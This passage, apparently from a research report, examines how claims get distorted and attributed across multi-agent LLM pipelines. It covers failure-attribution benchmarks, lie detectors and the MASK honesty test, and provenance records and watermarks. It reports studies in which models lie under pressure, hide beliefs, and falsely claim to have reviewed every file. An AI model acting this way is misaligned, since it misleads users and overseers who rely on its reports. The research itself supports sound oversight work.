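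0.905 × 0.843 × 0.919 × 0.936 × 0.915 ≈ 0.60.

Failures probably weren't independent, since a model that mishandles the format once is likely to do it again. The proportion would be 52% if no record failed twice, and could be as high as 84% if the same records kept failing.

In the mixed pipeline, nearly all the failures occurred at Mistral's stage, where only 64.6% of records were complete. Between 64.2% and 64.6% must therefore have passed all five stages, whether or not failures at different stages were independent. Anyone who inspected only the final stage, where 99.9% passed, would have thought the records nearly perfect, because an agent passes if it returns what it received, even if an earlier agent had damaged it.

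An agent can also copy a warning without acting on it. Cao and Dou measured whether agents kept a claim's support status, but not whether the status affected how they used the claim. Bronder (2026) has a little evidence on this in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* He starts with an agent that concludes from a half-finished conversation that a customer is on the enterprise plan. The agent saves this as a note, and nobody checks it. Four days later, another session retrieves the note as a database record with an identifier and a timestamp, so it now looks like something that somebody looked up.

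Bronder tested whether a model is more likely to adopt a false claim when it appears in a tool result. He asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. In one comparison, the model adopted a false code in 0 of 22 usable trials when an earlier assistant message stated it, and in 14 of 24 when a tool result contained it. A repeat four days later gave 0 of 24 and 7 of 24.

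In a third study, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, a tool result and a piece of ordinary text. He put the false code in one or the other. The model adopted the code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text, so the model gave the tool result no more weight than the text here. The earlier difference may have arisen because the model took the record, but not the assistant's remark, as something it was meant to use.

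In the first study, some tool results also carried extra fields that marked the claim as "unchecked". The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the code in the record was correct, it gave the right answer in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The warnings made the model more hesitant but no better at telling correct codes from false ones. This comparison was exploratory and changed ten fields at once, so it is weak evidence about any particular label. In a separate run, the model could check the code against a reliable source. It did so in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code.

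These results come from one researcher, one model and one artificial task. The model also had no evidence that the planted code was false, so adopting it may have been a sensible way to complete the exercise. Bronder is the paper's only author and accepts responsibility for all its claims, but AI models, including the one he was testing, helped with the design, statistical checks and editing.

### Finding the agent that made the error

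When a pipeline produces a false claim, an investigator with a full log can try to identify the agent responsible. The best-known test of this concerns failed tasks in general rather than distorted claims. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts read each log and identified the agent that made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They also marked where in the log that error occurred.

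Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same. The models read the whole log at once, judged it step by step, or repeatedly halved the part being searched. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, and some methods did worse than guessing. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run. A model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. In the Mill Bridge example each agent acts only once, but an agent that edits a report twelve times might have changed the same claim differently each time.

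Researchers have since proposed many other methods. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tries to separate errors that an agent makes from errors that it inherits. Some of the methods that *RecordRoute* (2026) surveys learn from successful runs as well as failed ones, and one marks a region of the log that probably contains the error. Progress is hard to judge because the newer tests also have problems.

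Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 dataset, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers made them by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This establishes the cause of a failure much more firmly than an expert's opinion does, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can help a model guess the answer. *BLADE* (2026) reports removing data that gave away where the errors were before testing its method on the dataset. On a different dataset, which mixes inserted and natural errors, *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that a simple classifier tied with GPT-4.1 although it read only one message at a time. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so their ranking depended on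 the proportion of each.

Many logs also omit each agent's input. An investigator needs the input as well as the output to know whether the summarising agent deleted a caveat or never received it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the TraceElephant dataset includes the input for every step, but then discards it so that the logs have the same form as older ones.

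A more basic problem is that experts disagree about which steps caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid three experienced engineers to examine 289 logs independently and mark every step that helped to cause the failure. The work took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. So if one engineer marked a step, the chance that a particular colleague had also marked it was about 48%.

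The disagreements often came from different views of what the agents should have done. For example, one engineer might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another would accept either order. The engineers' task here was also less specific than finding a single decisive error, so some disagreement was to be expected.

In and colleagues then asked models to mark steps several times and ranked the steps by how often a model marked them. On logs from hand-built systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking scored 0.44 for agreement with the engineers' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, and a random ranking scored 0.13. On logs from automatically generated systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combining rankings from different companies' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly. The researchers conclude that the poor results of 2025 were largely due to tests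 that accept only one answer. That may be partly true, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable, because a ranking can earn credit for several plausible steps, while the older test required exactly one.

Based on the 2025 results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a person remain responsible for deciding the cause of a failure when the decision has serious consequences, because one log can support several explanations.

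### Structured handoffs

Blame is easier to assign if every agent must give a definite answer at each stage. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this on three sets of multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked through the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simple pipelines, each agent passed on the question and its current answer. The "accountable" pipelines added a log of every stage and a structured handoff, which checked each output and passed it on in a consistent format.

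The accountable pipelines were more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, slightly less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. Accuracy rose most on programming questions with Claude in all three roles, from 61.4% to 97.6%.

Better handoffs probably did not produce most of that gain. Claude answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly when working alone, but its error rate as a planner was just 3.9%. In both cases it saw only the question, with no input from another agent, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the prompt or the required answer format. The best accountable pipelines were also only about as accurate as Gemini working alone, and Barrak reports that such pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model.

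The logs do make it possible to see where a right answer became wrong. Barrak's rule for wrong final answers works as follows:

- If the executor was right and the critic was wrong, the critic gets the blame.
- If the planner was right and the executor was wrong, and the critic did not repair the error, the executor gets the blame.
- In every other case, the planner gets the blame.

The rule always assigns a failure to one agent, sometimes without good reason. If all three agents gave wrong answers, it assigns the failure to the planner, even if the executor and the critic would have failed without the planner's bad example. Barrak's finding that most failures begin with the planner is therefore partly a result of the rule. The rule also works only when someone already knows the right answer. Barrak acknowledges that a pipeline in ordinary use would need a substitute, such as a test or a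 second agent that checks the work.

### Errors that need two agents

Sometimes no single agent is at fault for an error. Suppose a retrieval agent reports that a race is "26.2" long, leaving out "miles", and a writing agent assumes kilometres. Either agent could have prevented the error by being more careful. In another report, one agent gets the year of the race wrong, a second gets the city wrong, and the final sentence contains both mistakes.

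| Agent corrected | Missing unit | Wrong year and wrong city |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sentence is false | Sentence is false |
| First only | Sentence is true | Sentence is false |
| Second only | Sentence is true | Sentence is false |
| Both | Sentence is true | Sentence is true |

In the missing-unit example, correcting either error alone would have prevented the failure. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earlier error is the decisive one, so the failure is attributed to the retrieval agent. This convention is workable, but it reflects the order of events rather than the size of each agent's contribution. In the example with the wrong year and city, correcting only one error would not have prevented the failure, so neither error is decisive.

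*DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to cover such cases by blaming the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. This works if one agent supplied three wrong facts and another supplied one. It doesn't help when each agent supplied one wrong fact and the two matter equally, or when all that matters is whether the sentence is true, because then correcting either error alone leaves the sentence false.

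Errors that involve two agents may be common. *AUDITA* (2026) tests pipelines in which a solver works on a problem and an aggregator produces the final answer. In three sets of tests, the researchers held the solver and the aggregator jointly responsible for 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures. They had expected few failures to have joint causes, since many began with a single fault that they had inserted. These numbers depend on each agent's duties, because under *AUDITA*'s rules an agent is to blame only if it breaches a duty. If the aggregator's only job had been to pass on the solver's answer, it would presumably have escaped blame in many of these cases.

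Some methods can now attribute a failure to more than one agent. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs a model to name every agent that clearly contributed to a failure, or none if the evidence is too weak. It excludes agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions made things worse.

Under that rule, the retrieval agent in the Mill Bridge example would not be to blame, since it reported the article accurately. The merging agent would be, because it replaced "may" with "will", and so would the advice agent, because it chose the months. The summarising agent is harder to judge. It kept "may" but left out that the prediction came from one councillor. That omission contributed to the bad advice only if the merging agent would have been more cautious had it known the source.

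## How sincerity can be tested

Finding out which agent changed "may close" to "will close" doesn't show whether anybody believed the resulting claim. Most definitions of a sincere joint claim depend on what at least one person believed. If a model helped write the claim, it can also be useful to know what the model outputs when nobody is steering it towards a particular answer.

### Testing the person

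Suppose the department head insists that when she signed the relapse report, she did believe that the drug halves the risk of relapse. An auditor could ask her to:

- restate the claim in her own words;
- give her grounds for it;
- act on it;
- say what would make her withdraw it.

The auditor might test the restatement by asking the person who gave it whether the claim covers children or relapses after two years. Her answers show whether she understands the claim, and she can hardly believe it if she doesn't. But she may have read it for the first time last night, or she could understand it perfectly and think it false, like Moran's student who repeats the lectures' account of the Civil War.

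If she can say that 8 of 80 patients relapsed on the drug and 16 of 80 on placebo, she has evidence that could support a belief. But again, she may have looked the numbers up after somebody complained. Failing this test isn't conclusive either, because people often keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it.

Actions are harder to fake than words, but they can be hard to interpret. Suppose a manager who says she believes the claim has to book hospital beds for 1,000 patients on the drug. If the claim is true, 100 of them will relapse, and if it is false, 200 will. If an unused bed costs £1,000 and a missing bed costs £9,000, booking 100 beds has a lower expected cost than booking 200 only if she is more than 90% sure of the claim. If she is 80% sure, she could sincerely say she believes it and still book 200. Another manager might doubt the claim and book 100 because she can't afford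 more.

The last question tests whether she treats the claim as something evidence could overturn. "A trial of 2,000 patients that finds no difference" is a good answer, and the auditor can see later whether she sticks to it. But Zahra, the scientist who published a hypothesis she doubted, could probably answer the question better than most believers. A stubborn believer might say that nothing would change her mind and still be sincere.

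All four tests show what the department head thinks now, while the dispute is about what she thought when she signed. Dated notes or emails would be better evidence. The company could also test her before publication by showing her three versions of a sentence, such as "may halve", "halves" and "halved among 160 adults within six months", and asking which one she is about to sign. If she were guessing, she would get four such sentences right only one time in 81. Passing would show that she knew what the report claimed, but not that she believed it.

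### What would count as a belief in a model

One way to find out what a person believes is to offer her bets. This doesn't work for a model, which can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead, for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They think such a mechanism is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

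- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and gives the same verdict when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Researchers often look for these mechanisms with a probe, a separate program that takes some of the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and predicts from them whether the model treats the sentence as true. The probe doesn't receive the sentence itself.

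A probe can be accurate for the wrong reasons. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained "not". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a record of what is true in a consistent fictional world would also be coherent.

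Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, since some models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements, even when both are about cities. A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation of truth by altering it and watching the output. Suppose the altered representation marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation.

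Uniformity matters most for a claim like the one about relapse. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, so to apply it to claims about a new drug they have to assume that the model represents truth the same way for both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their criteria.

Lie detectors for models face a similar problem, because testing one requires a model that believes one thing and says another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to repeat it. They therefore trained models to mention a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model used feminine endings in a French translation because it assumed the user was female, then said it had no information about the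 user's gender.

Three detectors that relied on the models' internal states or on the probabilities of their answers did well when a prompt told a model to lie, with median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On the models trained to lie, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Another model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

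### Asking with and without pressure

It is possible to test for dishonesty without looking inside a model, by checking whether its answers change when it has a reason to say something false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with about 1,500 examples, each concerning a fact that can be checked. The test has four steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
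2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Another model works out what each answer commits to. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
4. A program compares the answers. A lie is a pressured answer that contradicts the neutral one, and an error is a neutral answer that contradicts the facts.

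For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that writes "4%" in a campaign leaflet but answers "11.4%" when asked neutrally has lied in the leaflet. If it gives "4%" both times, it is honest but wrong. If it answers "4%" when asked neutrally but writes "11.4%" in the leaflet, it has still lied in the leaflet, even though the figure there is correct.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have neither lied nor told the truth in at least 27%, because it avoided the question or showed no consistent belief.

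Models trained with more computing power made fewer errors but tended to lie more. The method may account for part of this, because MASK can count a lie only when a model's neutral answers agree, and larger models gave more consistent neutral answers.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports rerunning MASK on 12 models that process images as well as text, and compares their scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. Models that scored as more honest won slightly less often, but the correlation was only −0.16 (p = 0.61). With 12 models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.58 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence either way on whether MASK predicts deception elsewhere.

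More basically, the pressured answers may not be lies at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a MASK prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply, "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then assured him that the documents were safe. This reads more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI researcher.

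Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was sincere when it said so. This seems less of a problem for MASK, because Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence, and Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK role when told to stop role-playing. But dropping the role on request also makes it more likely that Gemini was acting.

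The neutral answer may not express a belief either. Consistent answers are some evidence of coherence but hardly any evidence of use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the term "default belief" for what a model's usual assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, which seems to describe what MASK elicits better. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and it agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This agreement supports the scoring, but it relies on another answer from the same model.

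Whether the model was lying or playing a part doesn't matter much to someone misled by a press statement. If the model would have given the right figure when asked neutrally, the pressure made the statement less reliable either way.

### What a model reports about its own work

A person who signs a model's work often relies on the model's account of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked such accounts against logs. They gave 12 models sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had done the review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

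The models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention any unread files. The table shows the results for four models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
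| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims, but its reports were misleading in 62 runs, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5. MASK counts only false statements, so a similar test would have missed most of Grok's misleading reports. Models that made false claims also missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as models that had read every file.

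Asking models how candid they usually are doesn't help much. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models said in 96.4% of their responses that they typically admit mistakes openly, but they did so 22.9% of the time when observed at work.

A signatory may also want to know which sources a model relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions and included a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its reply by naming any information its answer depended on, or writing "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer again at most once, and not influential if it did so at least three times.

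| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a suggestion that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 across the eleven leading models tested. If a suggestion determines 4% of a model's answers, then given the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, a reader who sees "none" should lower the estimated chance that the suggestion determined a particular answer only to about 3.7%. If the model credits the suggestion, that chance rises to about 17%, so the model would probably have given the same answer anyway.

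Zhou and colleagues then developed a training method called CREDIT, which rewrites the last line of a model's own replies to match the results of the reruns and trains the model on the corrected replies. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-8B failed to credit any influential suggestions. Afterwards it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of those that had no influence. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning didn't work nearly as well, because the model rarely repeated the acknowledgement in its final answer.

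CREDIT has a weakness that matters for pipelines. When two sources conflicted and the influential one was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited that answer in only 8–9% of cases. The method also depends on questions with a single short answer. If an agent rewrote a page on relapse without seeing the trial, it would be much harder to say what counts as the "same answer".

A model can also claim more than its sources support. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models small tables with a missing entry that could change the answer. The instructions said that a missing entry meant "unknown", and the model could look it up with one request. Qwen3-32B gave a definite but unsupported answer in 33 of 512 trials. Gemma 4 looked up the entry every time and never made this mistake.

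Bronder then went back to those 33 conversations and supplied different replies to the request the model hadn't made. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the entry undermined them, and kept all 33 when the entry supported them or the reply contained no information. This resembles asking a person what would make her withdraw a claim, except that Bronder could observe the withdrawal. It shows that the model would withdraw its unsupported answers in response to evidence, though only for one model and two kinds of artificial puzzle.

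Checking whether answers are correct can't replace this kind of test. In a separate experiment, 11 of 21 unsupported answers happened to be right.

Developers can also train models to admit their faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report, after its answer, whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI said that, averaged across its tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If it had broken instructions in 10% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 44% of those.

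Models also confess to things they haven't done. When Cooney and colleagues prepared training data for one of their lie detectors, they asked models whether they had just lied, and discarded any replies in which an honest model said it had. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a confession from a model in which the researchers had implanted no hidden behaviour. The model claimed to have goals such as maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details largely followed the wording of the question. A confession therefore needs to be checked against the log.

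### Drafts for someone else to sign

It can be unclear whether a model is speaking for itself. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists a category of MASK prompts called "Continuations", in which the model has to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes two scoring systems that disagreed about a draft that said George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. One system counted the model as asserting this because it had extended the draft, while the other treated the model as having committed itself to nothing.

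Anthropic and OpenAI set different limits on their models' honesty rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, so it doesn't treat persuasive writing or role-play that a user has set up as lying. It separately discourages Claude from deceiving third parties on a user's behalf. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models not to mislead users by default but lets users override this with explicit instructions.

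A draft written for someone else to sign can be both performative and sincere. If a minister asks a model to argue for a tax cut she already supports, she won't mistake the draft for the model's own opinion. But if a department head asks a model to find out what a trial showed and write it up for her to sign, the draft is also the model's answer to her question, and a wrong count would misinform her before it reached any reader. So the draft could be performative for its readers and still be a sincere statement to her, if models can make sincere statements at all.

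This would count the drafting agent's "may halve" as sincere, because the company relied on the pipeline to report the trial. Now suppose the analyst had asked a model to make the sentence punchier, and it had deleted "may". That would change the claim when he had asked only for a change of style, and he might not notice. The model could avoid the problem by telling him, outside the draft, that the evidence doesn't support the shorter version.

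### Combining the tests

Suppose a company has published the sentence "The drug halves the risk of relapse", drafted by a model, under a department head's name. An investigator knows whether the department head believed the sentence when she signed it, and has asked the model in neutral terms whether the drug halves the risk. There are four possible cases, since the department head either believed the sentence or didn't, and the model's answer either agrees with it or contradicts it. An automatic check flags the sentence whenever the model's answer contradicts it, whether or not the department head believed it.

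| Did she believe it? | Did the model's neutral answer agree? | Example | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She and the model have both seen a large trial that supports the claim | Passes a sincere claim |
| Yes | No | She has seen a large unpublished trial that the model has not | Flags a sincere claim |
| No | Yes | She knows that an unpublished trial failed, and the model has seen only the successful one | Passes an insincere claim |
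| No | No | She asked for a stronger sentence than either she or the model thought justified | Flags an insincere claim |

Checking only the published sentence couldn't distinguish these cases, because the wording is the same in all of them. Comparing the sentence with the model's neutral answer gives information about the model rather than the department head, so it gives the right verdict on her sincerity only when her belief happens to match the model's answer.

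If a company published 100 such claims, split 70, 15, 10 and 5 across the four cases in the order of the table, the check would flag 20 claims, of which only 5 were insincere. It would miss the other 10 insincere claims. The flags might still be useful for finding errors, since a sincere signatory may be wrong and the model right.

A signatory who never read the report also belongs in one of the two "No" rows, although she isn't lying. Asking her to restate the claim before publication would usually reveal that she hadn't read it. The same test wouldn't expose the signatory who knows about the failed trial, because she can explain the sentence, cite the successful trial and describe the evidence that would make her withdraw the claim, even though she already has that evidence. To expose her, the investigator would need to find the failed trial, or an email that shows she knew about it.

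## What a record of a claim's origin must contain

An investigator may have to search old emails to find out what a signatory knew, even though the company could have recorded it at the time. A provenance record is stored information about a claim's origin that travels with the claim or that a reader can look up. Several kinds already exist, and AI companies have begun to mark the text their models write. But most of these records cover a whole document or file, so a reader may learn that a model was involved without learning what happened to a particular claim.

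### Five requirements

A useful record has to give the origin of each claim separately. A report may contain forty claims and be wrong about one, such as a relapse rate. A note that "AI assisted with this report" doesn't show whether AI helped produce that figure.

A reader must also be able to find the record after the claim has been paraphrased. If the record depends on the exact words "halves the risk of relapse", it can't be found once someone writes "makes relapse half as likely". Every agent in the Mill Bridge pipeline reworded what it received, so such a record would have been useless after the first handoff.

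A record of a claim's origin should list the source of the claim separately from the source of its wording. A single "author" entry would be inaccurate for a peer reviewer who found a flaw in a proof and had a model write it up, and for a student who wrote every word of an essay whose thesis came from a model.

A record needs a separate entry for changes in a claim's strength. Checking whether each version follows from the other, as Cao and Dou propose, can find some of these changes. The analyst changed "may halve the risk" to "halves the risk". The second implies the first but not the reverse, so the analyst strengthened the claim. The test is less useful for the summarising agent, which cut "adults" and "within six months" to leave "8 of 80 on the drug relapsed". The shorter version follows from the longer one, so the agent seems only to have weakened the claim. The harm came later, when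 the drafting agent generalised from the counts without those limits. A record should therefore list what each contributor removed, even if the shorter version is true.

Finally, the record has to identify who endorsed the claim, and in which version. Suppose the department head had read and approved "may halve" on Monday, and the analyst had cut "may" on Tuesday. The head's approval shouldn't carry over to "halves". Software could cancel approvals when a claim's strength changes and keep them when only the spelling does, but a person or a model would still have to judge which kind of change it was.

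### The relapse claim, field by field

Here is what such a record might have contained on the day the company published the report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drug halves the risk of relapse (version 4) |
| Scope | All patients, no time limit |
| Strength | Unqualified |
| Source | One trial: 8 of 80 adults on the drug relapsed within six months, against 16 of 80 on placebo (version 1) |
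| Who found the source | Retrieval agent |
| Who chose the words | Drafting agent, except for "halves" (analyst) |
| Version 1 to 2 | Summarising agent removed "adults" and "within six months"; no reason given |
| Version 2 to 3 | Drafting agent turned the counts into a general statement with "may" |
| Version 3 to 4 | Analyst removed "may"; reason given: style |
| What the source supports | Nobody assessed this |
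| Who endorsed the claim | Nobody |
| Who is answerable | Department head, who signed the report without opening it |
| How these entries were made | Software logged the versions; the analyst typed his own reason |

The company probably would not have published the claim if the record had listed "nobody" in two consecutive rows. Filling in the record before publication would probably have helped more than consulting it afterwards, because whoever assessed what the trial supports would have had to look at the confidence interval.

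The record has separate rows for the source and for what the source supports, because a claim can come from a source that doesn't justify it. Wang and colleagues call such a claim an "attributable hallucination". The relapse sentence is a mild case, since the trial supports only a narrower, more cautious claim.

The last row follows another of their suggestions, to record how each entry came about. An automatic software log is good evidence that the analyst deleted a word. His own explanation of why he deleted it is weaker evidence, since he may have misremembered or had something to hide.

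Checking such records takes time. If a signatory needs three minutes to read a claim's history and compare the claim with its source, a report with forty claims takes two hours. Someone who signs ten such reports a week would spend half of a forty-hour week checking them. A company might reasonably keep full records only for claims that readers are likely to act on, and less detailed records for the rest.

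### Existing schemes

The table lists five existing or proposed schemes. The last column shows what a reader would learn about the deletion of "may" if the company had used each scheme in its basic form.

| Scheme | What it attaches to | What a reader would learn about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything its user chooses, including a claim | The analyst edited the sentence |
| C2PA manifest | A file | Nothing, unless somebody added the edit to the manifest |
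| Text watermark | A passage of some length | Nothing |
| Authorship graph | A version of a document | The analyst signed a later version |
| Faceted disclosure | A document, chapter, section or paragraph | Probably nothing, because a person made the edit |

PROV is a general model for describing provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). An entity is a thing, such as a draft. An activity, such as an edit, uses or produces entities. An agent is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. In the relapse example, the analyst is an agent whose edit used version 3 of the sentence and produced version 4.

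Since an entity in PROV can be almost anything, a company could give every claim its own entry and link each version to the one before. The claim could then be traced through paraphrases, provided that everyone who reworded it added an entry. But *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) points out that PROV is deliberately general and has no categories for distinguishing, say, a spelling correction from conceptual help. Deleting "may", which strengthens a claim, would be recorded much like deleting a comma. Companies could add categories such as "strengthened" and "endorsed", but they would have to agree on definitions to understand each other's records.

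The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed notes, called manifests, that accompany files. Software that creates or edits a file computes a short fingerprint of the contents, puts it in a manifest with statements about how the file was made, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the statements are true. If the company signed a manifest stating that a doctor had checked the report, readers could be sure only that the company had made that statement.

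Manifests are also easy to lose. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file, resaving it or taking a screenshot can remove the information. Somebody who copies the relapse sentence into an email doesn't copy the manifest with it.

In an example of the authorship graphs that Srivastava proposes, a model signs a draft and a person then signs the edited version, with a link back to the model's signature to show the order of contributions. He combines the graph with "proof-of-interaction", evidence that a person took a substantial part in producing a text. A text editor might supply this as a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that a person had edited the text without revealing the edits.

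The relapse report could pass this test even though its human editor made the claim worse. Hiding the analyst's edits would protect his privacy, but also hide the deletion that a reader most needs to know about. Srivastava's simpler suggestion, that an editor sign off on a passage after verifying it, seems better because it is closer to endorsement. The editor would still need to sign off on each claim, since an editor can verify most of a passage and miss one sentence.

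Xexéo proposes a vocabulary for describing how a writer used AI. Its core has three facets, Form, Generation and Evaluation, and an extended version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. Traceability covers only matters such as whether prompts, logs and earlier drafts are available. Because the facets are separate, a writer can report that a model generated a paragraph and a person fully reviewed it, or that a model helped with the ideas but none of its sentences remain. Such a report is much more informative than "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript", which Xexéo calls "often true but weak".

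A paragraph can contain several claims, though, and a reader couldn't tell from "fully reviewed" which of them somebody had compared with a source. Writers would also need to fill in the facets as they worked, because Zindulka and colleagues found that people soon forget which ideas came from a model.

Nobody has a good automatic way to fill in the row on what the source supports. Software can record what Wang and colleagues call a "candidate" link, meaning that content may have passed from a source into a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports it. An agent that reads thirty documents before writing five claims could create 150 such links, and somebody would have to judge each one. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests a complete chain of provenance, and they found few systems that report protecting their logs against tampering.

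### What a watermark can reveal

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would produce watermarked text. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might fit equally well, and a random number would normally determine the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern.

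A simplified version shows why the length of a text matters. Suppose the key gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Whenever several words would do equally well, the model picks two at random and keeps one that scores 1 if it can. Both score 0 a quarter of the time, so on average three quarters of the model's free choices score 1, compared with half of a human writer's. Over 100 free choices, the model would average 75 ones and the person 50. The standard deviation for the person is √(100 × ½ × ½), or 5, so a person would be very unlikely to reach 75. Over four free choices, the model would average three ones, but a person would get three or more about 31% of the time.

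"The drug halves the risk of relapse" has only seven words and may offer fewer than four free choices of word. Factual text generally offers few such choices. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". A correct report of the relapse trial likewise has to give the counts as 8 and 16, so the details a doubtful reader most wants to trace are the least likely to carry a mark.

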